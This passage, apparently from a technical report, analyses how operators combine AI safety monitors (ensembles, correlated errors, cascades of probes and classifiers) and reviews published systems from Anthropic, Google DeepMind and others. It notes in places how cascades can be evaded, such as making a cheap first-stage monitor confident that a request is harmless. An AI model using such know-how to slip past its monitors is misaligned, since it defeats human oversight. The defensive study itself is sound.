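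With two monitors, a service can flag an exchange if either monitor flags it, or only if both do. Suppose monitors A and B from the running example make their errors independently. Together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of harmful exchanges, so the "either" rule has a recall of 99%. Both monitors pass a harmless exchange with probability 0.95 × 0.999 = 94.9%, so the rule's false positive rate is about 5.1%. The "both" rule has a recall of 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and a false positive rate of 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.005%.

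| Rule | Harmful exchanges caught | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A alone | 90 | 49,995 | 0.18% |
| B alone | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| Either | 99 | about 50,945 | 0.19% |
| Both | 81 | about 50 | 62% |

Compared with B alone, the "either" rule catches nine more harmful exchanges and adds about 5,500 false alarms for each extra catch. The "both" rule misses nine more and avoids about 106 false alarms for each extra miss. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, B alone is the best of the three. A service that suspends accounts after a flag might still prefer the "both" rule, because most of its flags are correct.

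### When the monitors share errors

Real monitors rarely make independent errors. The table shows what happens if A and B miss the same ten harmful exchanges, and if A also raises all of B's false alarms.

| Misses | False alarms | "Either": caught | "Either": false alarms | "Both": caught | "Both": false alarms |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent | Independent | 99 | 50,945 | 81 | 50 |
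| The same ten | Independent | 90 | 50,945 | 90 | 50 |
| Independent | B's all within A's | 99 | 49,995 | 81 | 1,000 |
| The same ten | B's all within A's | 90 | 49,995 | 90 | 1,000 |

When A and B miss the same harmful content, the "either" rule has no benefit, because B catches nothing that A missed, while the "both" rule loses no recall. When they raise the same false alarms, the "both" rule has no benefit, because requiring A to flag the content too removes none of B's false alarms. In the last row, B flags only content that A also flags, so the "either" rule gives the same results as A alone, and the "both" rule gives the same results as B alone.

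Anyone considering the "either" rule should therefore check which harmful items both monitors miss, and anyone considering "both" should check which harmless items both flag. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards*, give the formula for partial overlap. If the monitors miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of harmful items, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then

share missed by both = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

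If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful content and their misses have a correlation of ρ, both miss 1% + 9% × ρ of it. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.5 increases the shared misses from 1% to 5.5%. It also lowers the recall of the "either" rule, which flags content when at least one monitor does, from 99% to 94.5%.

The formula also applies to false alarms, where even a very small correlation matters. If monitor A has a false positive rate of 5% and monitor B has a rate of 0.1%, a correlation of 0.1 increases the "both" rule's false alarms from 50 a day to about 740. With rates this different, the correlation can't exceed about 0.14, so 0.1 is near the maximum. The share of B's false alarms that A also flags is easier to interpret, and it rises from 5% to 74%.

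Hard negatives can cause this kind of overlap in otherwise unrelated monitors. Suppose about 10,000 harmless exchanges a day look like attacks, and all 1,000 of B's false alarms are among them. If A flags half of that group, and its errors there are unrelated to B's, both monitors will flag about 500 harmless exchanges, ten times the number expected if their errors were independent overall.

### The best possible rule

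Neither simple rule uses the scores. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from the 1930s by the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, identifies the best rule that does. For a given false positive rate, flagging the exchanges with the highest joint likelihood ratios gives the most recall. For scores *s*₁ and *s*₂, the joint ratio is

Λ(*s*₁, *s*₂) = P(*s*₁, *s*₂ | harmful) / P(*s*₁, *s*₂ | harmless).

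The service flags an exchange if Λ > *c*, and chooses *c* so that P(Λ > *c* | harmless) = α, the false positive rate it can accept. No other rule with a false positive rate of at most α has higher recall. (When many exchanges have a ratio of exactly *c*, the service may need to flag a random share of them to reach α.)

Flagging harmless exchanges uses up the allowed false positive rate, and Λ measures how much recall the service gains in return. The service should therefore flag the combinations of scores with the highest Λ first.

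Two bare verdicts have only four combinations. If A and B make independent errors, the running example gives these figures:

| Verdicts | Harmful exchanges | Harmless exchanges | Joint ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both flag | 81 | 50 | 16,200 |
| Only B flags | 9 | 950 | 95 |
| Only A flags | 9 | 49,945 | 1.8 |
| Neither flags | 1 | 948,955 | 0.01 |

Adding one row at a time produces the "both" rule, then B alone, then the "either" rule. Reviewers can also use this order to decide what to read first. If they can read 500 exchanges a day, they can read all 131 that both monitors flagged and 369 that only B flagged, and find about 84 harmful exchanges. If they read B's flags in the order they arrive, they would find 41.

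A flag from one monitor can be stronger evidence of harm than flags from two. If monitors A and B miss harmful exchanges independently but A repeats all of B's false alarms, an exchange that both flag is harmful only 7.5% of the time. An exchange that only B flags is certain to be harmful, because A would also have flagged a false alarm. No real pair of monitors would be that extreme, but the example shows why an operator can't work out the joint ratio from each monitor's error rates alone.

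Estimating the joint ratio takes far more data when the scores are continuous. If each score is divided into ten bins, two monitors produce 100 combinations and three produce 1,000. With 300 labelled harmful items, the two-monitor table has an average of three per combination. Harmless traffic is plentiful, but at a false positive rate of 0.1%, only 100 of every 100,000 harmless exchanges fall into the flagged combinations, and those 100 are spread across all of them.

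Unlabelled traffic can't fill that gap. It is a good substitute for harmless traffic at low scores, but 81 of the 131 double flags in the example are harmful. Reviewers therefore have to label the double-flagged exchanges, where the estimate matters most.

### Practical ways to merge scores

Operators use simpler methods that need less data. In the table, *z*₁ and *z*₂ are two monitors' logits for the same exchange.

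| Method | Combined score | Data needed to set it up |
|---|---|---|
| Summed log ratios | log LR₁ + log LR₂ | Labelled harmful and harmless items for each monitor, which need not be the same items |
| Averaged logits | (*z*₁ + *z*₂) / 2 | None, if the logits are already on comparable scales |
| Logistic regression | *b* + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ | Labelled items that every monitor has scored and none has trained on |
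| Majority vote | Number of flags | None beyond each monitor's own threshold |

The first three methods also need a sample of harmless traffic to set the threshold on the combined score. A threshold chosen for one monitor generally won't work for the combination.

Summing log ratios gives the best possible rule if the scores are independent among harmful items and also among harmless ones. When they aren't, the sum counts the same evidence more than once, as can happen with repeated turns in a conversation. If a service ran monitor B twice and treated the results as independent, a double flag would appear to be right 99% of the time, when it would actually be right 8% of the time. Two guard models trained on much the same data could produce a milder version of this error.

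Averaging logits ranks exchanges in the same order as summing log ratios if both monitors are calibrated. Without calibration, the monitor with the more extreme logits tends to determine the average. Suppose an overconfident monitor gives an exchange a logit of −10 and another monitor gives it 3. The average is −3.5, which is below a threshold of 0, so the exchange isn't flagged. If calibrating the overconfident monitor requires dividing its logits by a temperature of 5, the −10 becomes −2 and the average becomes 0.5, which is enough for a flag. A temperature of 5 is realistic, since most of the temperatures Hu fitted to general-purpose models were higher.

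Logistic regression on the scores is a form of stacking, which means training a small model on the outputs of other models. It can learn to discount duplicates. For two copies of a calibrated monitor, the fitted weights would add up to 1, whereas summing the scores gives each copy a weight of 1. But with few harmful examples, the weights can change greatly from one training sample to the next. Ordinary logistic regression also minimises the average loss over all training items, which isn't the same as maximising recall at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

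A learned combination can also do worse than a plain average. Nguyen-Huu, Phan and Nguyen-An (2026), in *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection*, compared methods for recognising network traffic that controls malware. Averaging four models' probabilities gave an F1 of 0.878, compared with 0.856 for the best single model and 0.781 for stacking, which learns how to combine the models. Flagging everything would have scored 0.711. Each method's F1 had a standard deviation of more than 0.12 across the five test folds, so the ranking could change with other data. The study also provides little evidence about AI content, but it is still a reason to test a plain average before adopting a learned combination.

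A majority vote works with monitors that return only verdicts. Three monitors with independent errors, each with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, would together have 97.2% recall and a false positive rate of about 0.7%. But if two of the three are near-copies, they will almost always outvote the third. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) describes a system in which nine models vote on whether German tweets are harmful, on the principle that different models make different errors. Running nine compact models in parallel takes 50 to 75 gigabytes of memory, and versions that include a model with 128 billion parameters take 240 to 530 gigabytes.

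All four methods need a rule for missing answers. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, asked three reasoning models for safety scores and limited each reply to 16 tokens. None returned a valid score for any of 100 prompts, because their hidden reasoning used up the limit. If the software treats an empty reply as a low score, a monitor that has stopped working will lower every average and count as a "safe" vote on every exchange.

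### Monitors that enforce different policies

A low score can mean that an exchange is harmless or that the monitor's policy doesn't cover that kind of harm. ShieldGemma's narrow policy leaves out many of the harms in BeaverTails. Averaging the monitors' scores treats both kinds of low score as evidence of safety. If a monitor that covers self-harm gives an exchange a logit of 4, and one that doesn't gives it −6, the average is −1. If only one of three monitors covers self-harm, a majority vote could miss every case of it, even if that monitor catches them all.

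A safer method is to merge scores within each category, using only the monitors that cover it, and to flag the exchange if any category passes its threshold. This is the "either" rule again, so false alarms accumulate. The combined false positive rate is at least the highest category's rate and at most the sum of all the categories' rates. Ten categories at 0.01% each could therefore reach a combined rate of 0.1%.

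A monitor with a broader policy than the service's causes the opposite problem. One that covers every kind of fraud would add flags that are errors under Anthropic's cyber policy, which excludes fraud without malware. *AILuminate* (2025), a public benchmark of AI safety, handles this by choosing a single policy. Its developers considered Llama Guard, WildGuard, Aegis, ShieldGemma and several general-purpose models for the ensemble that grades responses, and treated each candidate as a classifier for the benchmark's own policy.

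Monitors can also have different strengths even when they apply the same policy. *Poly-Guard* (2025) reports that 19 guard models varied in which domains they handled best, and that LLM Guard did especially well on social media. Weights fitted on social media posts could therefore favour the wrong monitor for questions about cybersecurity.

### Anthropic's ensemble of a probe and a classifier

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues tested whether combining a probe with an external classifier works better than combining two external classifiers. They reused the roughly 7,000 red-teaming exchanges from their probe tests, which came from people whose exchanges had not been used to train the classifiers. The probe read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4. They fine-tuned the small external classifier from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the extra-small one from an internal model about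 a third the size.

For each pair, the team took a weighted average of the two logits:

*z* = α*z*₁ + (1 − α)*z*₂

With thresholds set so that each pair, and each monitor alone, refused 0.1% of WildChat, the probe and the small classifier together let through the fewest attacks, far fewer than either did alone. Combining the two external classifiers improved only modestly on either one alone, even though running both costs more than adding a probe.

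The team chose α for each pair by minimising successful attacks on the test set, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new attacks. This probably matters little for the best pair, since equal weights did nearly as well. The production system's weights are also close to equal, at 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues explain the gain using the monitors' Spearman rank correlation, which measures how similarly two monitors order the same exchanges. The correlation was lower between the probe and the small classifier than between the two external classifiers. This is perhaps surprising, because the probe had learned from another external classifier's scores. The difference may come from the probe's access to the main model's activations.

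A simple model shows why lower correlation would help. Suppose each of two equally good monitors gives harmful and harmless items bell-shaped distributions of scores with the same spread, and the harmful average is *d* standard deviations higher. If their scores have a correlation of ρ within each group, averaging increases the separation to

*d* × √(2 / (1 + ρ)).

With *d* = 3, one monitor has a recall of 46% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The average of two has a recall of:

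| Correlation between scores | Recall at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.9 | 50% |

The published correlations cover only the red-teaming exchanges, though. In the simple model, the gain depends just as much on the correlation among harmless exchanges, because averaging the scores allows a lower threshold when the monitors' false alarms are unrelated. A rank correlation over all the attacks also doesn't directly show how many of them both monitors miss. Two monitors could rank the easy attacks quite differently and still miss the same few hard ones.

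The ensemble may also raise false alarms that the WildChat threshold doesn't account for. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, and a random sample of chatbot conversations may contain few such requests. An operator copying this design should measure false alarms among scientists separately.

### Measuring shared errors and the ceiling they set

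To measure shared errors, an evaluator runs every monitor on the same labelled items, at the thresholds planned for the service, and counts errors on harmful and harmless items separately. Suppose two monitors each miss 20 of 200 harmful items. If their errors were independent, they would miss about two of the same items. If they miss 12 of the same items, the "either" rule, which flags an item when at least one monitor does, has a recall of 94% instead of 99%. The 95% Wilson interval for the share that both miss is 3.5% to 10.2%, which excludes the 1% expected under independence, so chance alone is a poor explanation.

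Different statistics make this overlap look larger or smaller. The correlation between the two sets of misses is 0.56. Another common measure, the Q-statistic, is

Q = (*ad* − *bc*) / (*ad* + *bc*),

where *a* is the number of items both monitors get right, *d* the number both get wrong, and *b* and *c* the numbers that only one gets right. Here *a* is 172, *d* is 12, and *b* and *c* are 8 each, so Q is 0.94. Both measures are 0 for independent errors, but their other values aren't comparable. The count of 12 shared misses is more useful than either, because it gives the recall directly.

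Without item-level results, an operator can only calculate a range for how often two monitors flag the same items. In Hu's benchmark, flagging every item that either WildGuard or Llama Guard 3 flags could give a recall from 89.1% (WildGuard's own) to 100% and a false positive rate from 13.1% to 17.9%. Hu has released every model's verdict on every item, so anyone can count the actual overlap.

A rule that requires at least one flag cannot catch items that every monitor misses. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues found that pairs of their models both misclassified 14% to 17% of the network traffic. The two strongest models had a Q-statistic of 0.983, which means they tended to be right or wrong on the same items. An oracle, a hypothetical combiner that is right whenever at least one model is right, would have reached an F1 of 0.887, only slightly more than the 0.878 that plain averaging reached.

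Nguyen-Huu and colleagues say that no combiner could recover the items that both models get wrong. That is true for a rule that chooses between the models' verdicts, but merging their scores can sometimes recover such items. Suppose two independent monitors each give an exchange a likelihood ratio of 100, too low for either to flag it. The joint ratio is 10,000, which makes the exchange about as likely to be harmful as not at the example service. The only harmful exchanges that no combination can catch are those that every monitor scores as harmless.

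The oracle can also greatly overestimate the benefit of combining monitors. A monitor that flags everything and one that flags nothing are never both wrong, so their oracle is always right, but combining them doesn't help identify harmful content. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of legal questions. A majority vote was correct on 84.3%, while the best single model was correct on 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

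Models from different families can also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. The tasks weren't content moderation, but an operator who picks the two monitors with the best individual results could likewise end up with two that make the same errors.

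One way to model shared difficulty comes from *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026). Each monitor *j* has a hidden value for every item,

*Z*ⱼ = √ρ *U* + √(1 − ρ) *ξ*ⱼ,

where *U* is common to all the monitors, *ξ*ⱼ is specific to one, and both follow the standard bell curve. A monitor makes an error if its *Z*ⱼ falls below a cutoff. If each monitor misses 10% of harmful items and ρ is 0.5, the shares that all of them miss are:

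| Number of monitors | Missed by all, independent errors | Missed by all, ρ = 0.5 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.6% |

With five monitors, assuming independence would understate the shared misses by a factor of about 600. Each added monitor would also add false alarms under the "either" rule.

### Studies in which combining added little

Leong's results show how quickly the benefit of adding classifiers can shrink. An attack had produced 49 harmful inputs that one classifier scored as safe. The best additional classifier caught 46 of them, a second raised the total to 48, and a third caught no more. Leong didn't readjust the thresholds, so each addition could raise the false positive rate but not lower it. Leong found no clear evidence that classifiers with different architectures complemented each other better, but tested only four classifiers,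 too few to rule this out.

Alotaibi and Ahmed studied seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open chat model. The safeguards were a guard model, two probes, two filters based on the text's statistics, a system prompt that encourages refusals, and a method that votes over altered copies of the prompt. Without safeguards, an automated attack succeeded in 74% of attempts. The guard model alone reduced this to 3.0%, and all seven safeguards together reduced it to 2.3%. The difference between these two rates is too small to distinguish from chance.

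None of the four pairs tested did better than its stronger member. The attack succeeded in 74.7% of attempts against the two probes together and in 72.7% against the better probe alone. Adding a monitor under the "either" rule can't let more through on identical inputs, but here the attack adapted to each combination separately. None of the pairs included the guard model, and most of the other safeguards had barely reduced the attack's success on their own. The results therefore show that adding one weak safeguard to another may achieve nothing, but they don't show whether combining two good guard models would help.

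The six safeguards other than the guard model worked better together than any one of them did alone. The attack succeeded in 57.3% of attempts against all six, compared with 64.7% against the best single safeguard. Combining the individual results on paper had predicted 47.3%, so the assembled system achieved less than half of the expected improvement when the team tested it.

The study also shows how a correlation between safeguards can mislead. On 800 attack prompts, one filter and one probe correlated perfectly because neither blocked any of them. For the same reason, both also correlated perfectly with the unprotected model, which Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including in any such comparison. Much of the apparent overlap between safeguards came from how readily the unprotected model answered each request, rather than from similarities between the safeguards. Accounting for this reduced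 the average correlation across the 15 pairs without the guard model from 0.585 to 0.171.

False refusals increased sharply. The team ran the seven safeguards one at a time on 100 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, and at least one safeguard led to a refusal on 60 of them. If the refusals had been independent, they would have affected 81 prompts, so the overlap meant fewer false refusals, as shared false alarms do under the "either" rule. But the assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the safeguards alter the prompt or its context, which changes both what the main model does and what the other safeguards check. Monitors that only read and score the text would not interact in this way.

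Outside content moderation, *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested four ensembles of three models each on medical questions. The ensembles didn't reliably beat their best member, and all three models agreed on many of the high-risk errors. A service that sends an exchange to a human reviewer only when its monitors disagree would miss errors like these.

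## Cascades that call expensive monitors only when needed

An ensemble runs every monitor on every exchange, even though almost all traffic is harmless. A cascade runs a cheap monitor on everything and an expensive one only on exchanges the cheap one escalates. Escalating fewer exchanges saves more money, but the service misses harmful exchanges that the cheap monitor fails to escalate.

### What a cascade costs

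If every exchange costs about the same to check, the average cost per exchange is

cost = first-stage cost + escalated share × second-stage cost.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use this formula. They calculate the escalated share from harmless examples only, because harmful ones are a negligible part of real traffic.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a two-stage cascade that Anthropic built before its production system. Both stages were language models fine-tuned as exchange classifiers, and the first cost about a third as much to run as the second. It escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 3 units per exchange, the average is

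1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units.

The first stage accounts for 1 / 1.3 = 77% of the total, which matches the figure Cunningham and colleagues report. Running the second stage on everything would use 3 units, so the cascade saves about 57%.

Escalating fewer exchanges would not save much more, because the system would use 1 unit per exchange even with no escalation. A first stage that needs less compute would save much more. With an activation probe, which takes almost no compute to run, and the same 10% escalated, the average would fall from 1.3 units to about 0.3.

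The formula fits the total saving less well. The updated second-stage classifier alone used about a third as much compute as the exchange classifier it replaced, so the cascade should have cut compute by a factor of 3 × 3 / 1.3 = 6.9, but the reported factor is 5.4. Rounding in the inputs could explain part of the gap.

### Why the first stage limits recall

If the first stage clears an exchange, the second stage never checks it. The recall of the whole cascade is therefore

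share of harmful items escalated × second-stage recall on those items.

If the first stage escalates only 90 of 100 harmful exchanges, the cascade can catch at most 90, however good the second stage is. False alarms in the first stage matter much less, because users notice only those that the second stage repeats. The first stage can therefore have a false positive rate that would be too high for a monitor that blocks people.

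The table uses monitor C from the earlier examples as the first stage and monitor B as the second. It assumes that they make independent errors and that B costs 50 times as much to run as C.

| False positive rate of C | Exchanges escalated | Harmful exchanges escalated | Harmful exchanges caught | False alarms | Cost compared with B on everything |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 10,059 | 60 | 54 | 10 | 3% |
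| 5% | 50,085 | 90 | 81 | 50 | 7% |
| 20% | 200,079 | 99 | 89 | 200 | 22% |
| B on everything | – | – | 90 | 1,000 | 100% |

Monitor C would be useless by itself at a false positive rate of 20%. But using it at that rate to decide what monitor B checks catches only about one fewer harmful case than running B on everything, and costs 78% less.

The cascade also removes 800 of B's false alarms because it works like the "both" rule for ensembles, except that it skips the second check when the first has already settled the result. False alarms that the two monitors share would remain, as they do under that rule.

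Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found a small benefit of this kind in tests on prompts about biological weapons. At some settings, a cascade did better than running their strongest classifier on every prompt. They think the first stage removed more of that classifier's false alarms than of its correct detections.

Their two best first stages were a probe that takes a moving average over tokens and a copy of the main model's last layer retrained as a classifier. Each cut the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. The probe did best when the budget was below 5% of the strongest classifier's cost.

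These results come from a fixed set of prompts. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues caution that the cascade may be less robust than these results suggest, because an attacker who can make the weaker monitor confident that a prompt is harmless doesn't have to get past the stronger one.

### Four rules for what to escalate

Published cascades choose what to escalate in different ways:

- Anthropic escalates every exchange that scores above a threshold.
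- Google DeepMind uses two thresholds. The probe clears items below the lower one and flags items above the upper one, and a language model decides the rest.
- McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, rank a batch of items by score and escalate a fixed share of them, those nearest the median.
- Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, train another probe to predict how much the second monitor would improve on the first, and escalate items with a high predicted gain.

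*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* defines the gain from escalation as the probability the second monitor gives to the correct label, minus the probability the first monitor gives to it. If a harmful item scores 0.04 on the first monitor and 0.90 on the second, the gain is 0.86. A negative gain means escalation would make the score worse.

Six invented items show how the rules differ:

| Item | True label | First score | Second score | Gain |
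|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1. Everyday question | harmless | 0.02 | 0.01 | +0.01 |
| 2. Disguised request | harmful | 0.04 | 0.90 | +0.86 |
| 3. Security homework | harmless | 0.40 | 0.10 | +0.30 |
| 4. Vague request | harmful | 0.55 | 0.35 | −0.20 |
| 5. Guide to installing patches | harmless | 0.93 | 0.02 | +0.91 |
| 6. Open request for malware | harmful | 0.97 | 0.99 | +0.02 |

Suppose the service flags final scores above 0.5, and the second score replaces the first when it escalates an item. (Some published systems average the two scores instead.) For the last row below, also suppose that the gains are predicted perfectly.

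| Rule | Items escalated | Harmful items caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No escalation | none | 4, 6 | 5 |
| Everything above 0.30 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6 | none |
| Between 0.30 and 0.90 | 3, 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Two nearest the median | 3, 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Two highest predicted gains | 2, 5 | 2, 4, 6 | none |

The single threshold sends every high-scoring item to the second monitor, which corrects the false alarm on the patching guide but wrongly clears the vague request. The disguised request scores too low to be escalated. A threshold of 0.03 would escalate it, but might also escalate most exchanges in live traffic.

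Calling the language model only for scores between two thresholds saves two calls, but exchanges above the upper threshold are flagged without a check, so the patching guide stays flagged. This could be a serious problem when harm is rare. If 0.1% of harmless exchanges at the example service scored above the upper threshold, users would get about 1,000 false alarms a day that the language model never checked. This method also clears the disguised request.

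The median rule picks the same two items as the band, but only because half of the six items are harmful. If the batch had 94 more everyday questions with scores of 0.02, the median would fall to 0.02 and both calls would go to everyday questions, so the results would be no better than the probe's own.

The same would happen on the example service's traffic. Monitor C scores 99 of the 100 harmful exchanges in roughly the top 20%, but a rule that escalates the middle 10% covers only the 45th to 55th percentiles. That middle band would have to widen to about 60% of traffic to reach the 80th percentile, where the top 20% begins.

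Predicted gain is the only one of the four criteria that can pick out the disguised request without escalating nearly everything. It gets all six items right with two calls, but real predictions are far from perfect. The predictor has to recognise the kinds of item that the first monitor gets wrong, using the same activations as that monitor. If a new disguise makes a harmful request look ordinary in those activations, the predicted gain will probably be near zero and the cascade will clear the request.

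The gain also weights corrected false alarms and corrected misses equally. With only one call available, this rule would check the patching guide instead of the disguised request. An operator who considers a miss 999 times as bad as a false alarm would need to give corrected misses 999 times the weight.

Under any of these rules, measuring how much harm the first stage cleared requires reviewing a sample of the cleared exchanges.

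### Google DeepMind's cascade

Kramár and colleagues combined their cyber-misuse probes with Gemini models prompted to look for attacks. They sent an item to the language model only if its probe score fell between two thresholds, which they chose separately because the best range need not be centred on the probe's own threshold. To set the thresholds, they started by sending every item to the language model, then returned items to the probe from the lowest and highest scores inwards, each time choosing the end that added the least error per call avoided.

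Randomly switching between two pairs of thresholds can produce a better trade-off at some budgets, but the lowest error can always be achieved without randomness. Avoiding randomness also helps security, because random routing would let an attacker repeat the same prompt until it took the more favourable route.

The team reports that a cascade calling Gemini 2.5 Flash on 8% of items had a lower test error than either the probe or Flash alone, at roughly 2% of Flash's cost. But under the cost formula, if all items cost the same, escalating 8% of them should cost at least 8% as much as running Flash on everything. An appendix puts the escalated share for the same cascade at about 3%, which is closer to the reported cost. Prompt length could explain the remaining gap. Some test prompts have nearly a million tokens, so if the probe handled most of those alone, the cost would fall much faster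 than the number of calls.

The paper's introduction also says that the cascade has a lower miss rate than the language model alone. But the graph it cites shows a weighted error, which counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a miss. A cascade could lower that error by raising fewer false alarms, even if it missed just as many attacks.

The 95% confidence intervals are also wide and overlap for most settings, and Kramár and colleagues advise caution about the apparent order of the methods. The intervals also measure different things. The probe's interval shows how much its error would vary if the team trained another 100 versions and picked the best on validation data. The language model's interval reflects the limited size of the test set.

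For the cascade, the team combined the two intervals using an approximation:

cascade error ≈ (1 − escalated share) × probe error + escalated share × language model error.

The approximation gives an error of 2.59%, using the published errors of 2.64% for the probe and 2.04% for Flash, with 8% of items escalated. It can never give an error below both components' errors, although the cascade is supposed to show that result, because it treats escalated items as typical when a cascade escalates the ones the probe finds hard. The cascade's interval is therefore only a rough guide. The best cascade setting may also look slightly too good because the team compared settings on the test data.

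Cascades with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage had lower errors at every cost than those with the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though the team left out the cost of Pro's hidden reasoning.

### Escalating uncertain items or likely corrections

McKenzie and colleagues used probes that read the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to detect high-stakes conversations, in which a model's output could lead to significant harm. This category includes harmless requests for medical advice as well as misuse. The best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. The researchers concluded that the probes were too weak to act alone at that rate but could work as initial filters, where a false positive rate of 20% to 40% might be acceptable.

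The cascade escalated between 10% and 100% of items and averaged the two monitors' scores. It treated probe scores near the median as uncertain because the probe was poorly calibrated, so a score of 0.5 didn't reliably mark the uncertain cases. The cascade typically matched a language-model monitor's area under the ROC curve at a half to a third of the cost. For example, escalating 40% of items to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B did as well as running that model on everything. With the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the cascade cost less but didn't beat the monitor's best result.

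Half the items in the test sets were high-stakes, the proportion at which the median rule works best. McKenzie and colleagues also removed items that GPT-4o, the model they used for labelling, rated as ambiguous or labelled with low confidence. In practice, an operator would have to escalate many such items, and the second monitor might be unreliable on them too.

Pona and colleagues compared their method with the median rule on four of the same data sets. In one example, the probe confidently scored a conversation about damaging somebody's car as low-stakes. The median rule ranked the conversation 100th out of 128 for escalation, far outside a budget of 20%. The new predictor escalated it, and the second monitor scored it correctly.

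In another example, the probe correctly classified a wrist scan report as low-stakes, but the second monitor gave it a probability close to 1 of being high-stakes. The median rule escalated the report, which made the result worse, while the predictor did not escalate it.

When up to 35% of items could be sent to the second monitor, Gemma-3-27B, the new method's ROC area was 4.0 points higher than the median rule's and its accuracy was 2.8 points higher, averaged over three training runs. Nearly all the improvement came from choosing better items to send, since sending the 35% of each batch with the highest predicted gain improved results almost as much. The advantage remained when Pona and colleagues used the same rule to merge scores in both methods, which normally merge them differently.

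The method can also escalate fewer items than its budget allows. In one test, the second monitor was a small Llama model that did worse than the probe on average. With a budget of 80% of items, the method escalated only about 35% and still did better than the median rule, which escalated the full 80%.

The predictions are fairly crude. Their rank correlation with the true gains was 0.33 for the strong second monitor and 0.57 for the weak one. This was enough to improve the choice of items overall, but many individual predictions must have been poor.

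Pona and colleagues also provide statistical guarantees. Their method tests candidate thresholds on labelled data and keeps only those that pass. An operator can choose between a limit on the escalated share and a minimum accuracy, each with 90% confidence. The team checked a minimum accuracy of 80% on 500 random splits of the data:

| Result over 500 splits | With the statistical test | Without it |
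|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy below 80% on new items | 5.6% | 43.6% |
| Splits in which the method found a threshold | 66.0% | 99.2% |
| Average share escalated when it found one | 45.2% | 20.8% |

Reliability therefore required more than twice as many calls, and in a third of the splits the method found no threshold it could guarantee. Like other finite-sample guarantees, this one may not hold if new items differ from the labelled ones. Accuracy is also a poor target when harm is rare. The same approach could limit the miss rate instead, but that would require many labelled harmful items from realistic traffic.

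### Anthropic's production system

The first stage of Anthropic's production cascade is a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the second is a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe scores every exchange while the model is writing, so the cascade can escalate an exchange to the classifier partway through a response. The final score for an escalated exchange is a weighted average of the two monitors' logits.

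In the month-long shadow deployment, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, the example service would have 55,000 escalations a day, and the second stage would clear about 99% of them.

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems, with the compute cost of the oldest design set at 100:

| System | Relative compute cost | Live traffic refused |
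|---|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The production system uses about an eighth as much compute as the earlier cascade and about a fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier. The cost formula gives an estimate reasonably close to the reported 3.5. Running the updated second-stage classifier on everything would come to about 50 on this scale, and 5.5% of that is 2.75.

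A test on stored red-teaming exchanges suggested an even larger saving. A cascade of the probe and the small external classifier stopped more attacks than that classifier alone, at a hundredth of the cost. Nearly all of the cascade's cost comes from the second stage, which implies that it escalated about 1% of traffic. At the 5.5% escalation rate measured on live traffic, the formula gives a cost about 18 times lower than the classifier's alone.

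The refusal rates don't improve as steadily as the costs. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's announcement of the system, describes the production system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The 0.38% comes from a 2025 paper on an earlier version. Anthropic's newer implementation of that design refused 0.073% of traffic, and the production system refused about a third less than that. The exchange classifier and the earlier cascade both refused less than the production system.

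Even these differences may not be due to the classifiers. The paper says the rates come from the first week of live traffic, but it also attributes the production system's 0.05% to the month of shadow deployment. The systems also protected different Claude models, and a different mix of users could easily change rates this small. The announcement calls 0.05% the refusal rate on harmless queries, but it is the share of all traffic the system flagged, including any harmful requests.

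The main reasons to prefer the production system are therefore its lower cost and its better results in red-teaming. According to Anthropic, the original classifiers added 23.7% to compute costs, while the new system would add about 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic. If the two had been equally hard to evade, a service that could afford the earlier cascade might reasonably have preferred it for its lower refusal rate.

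### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

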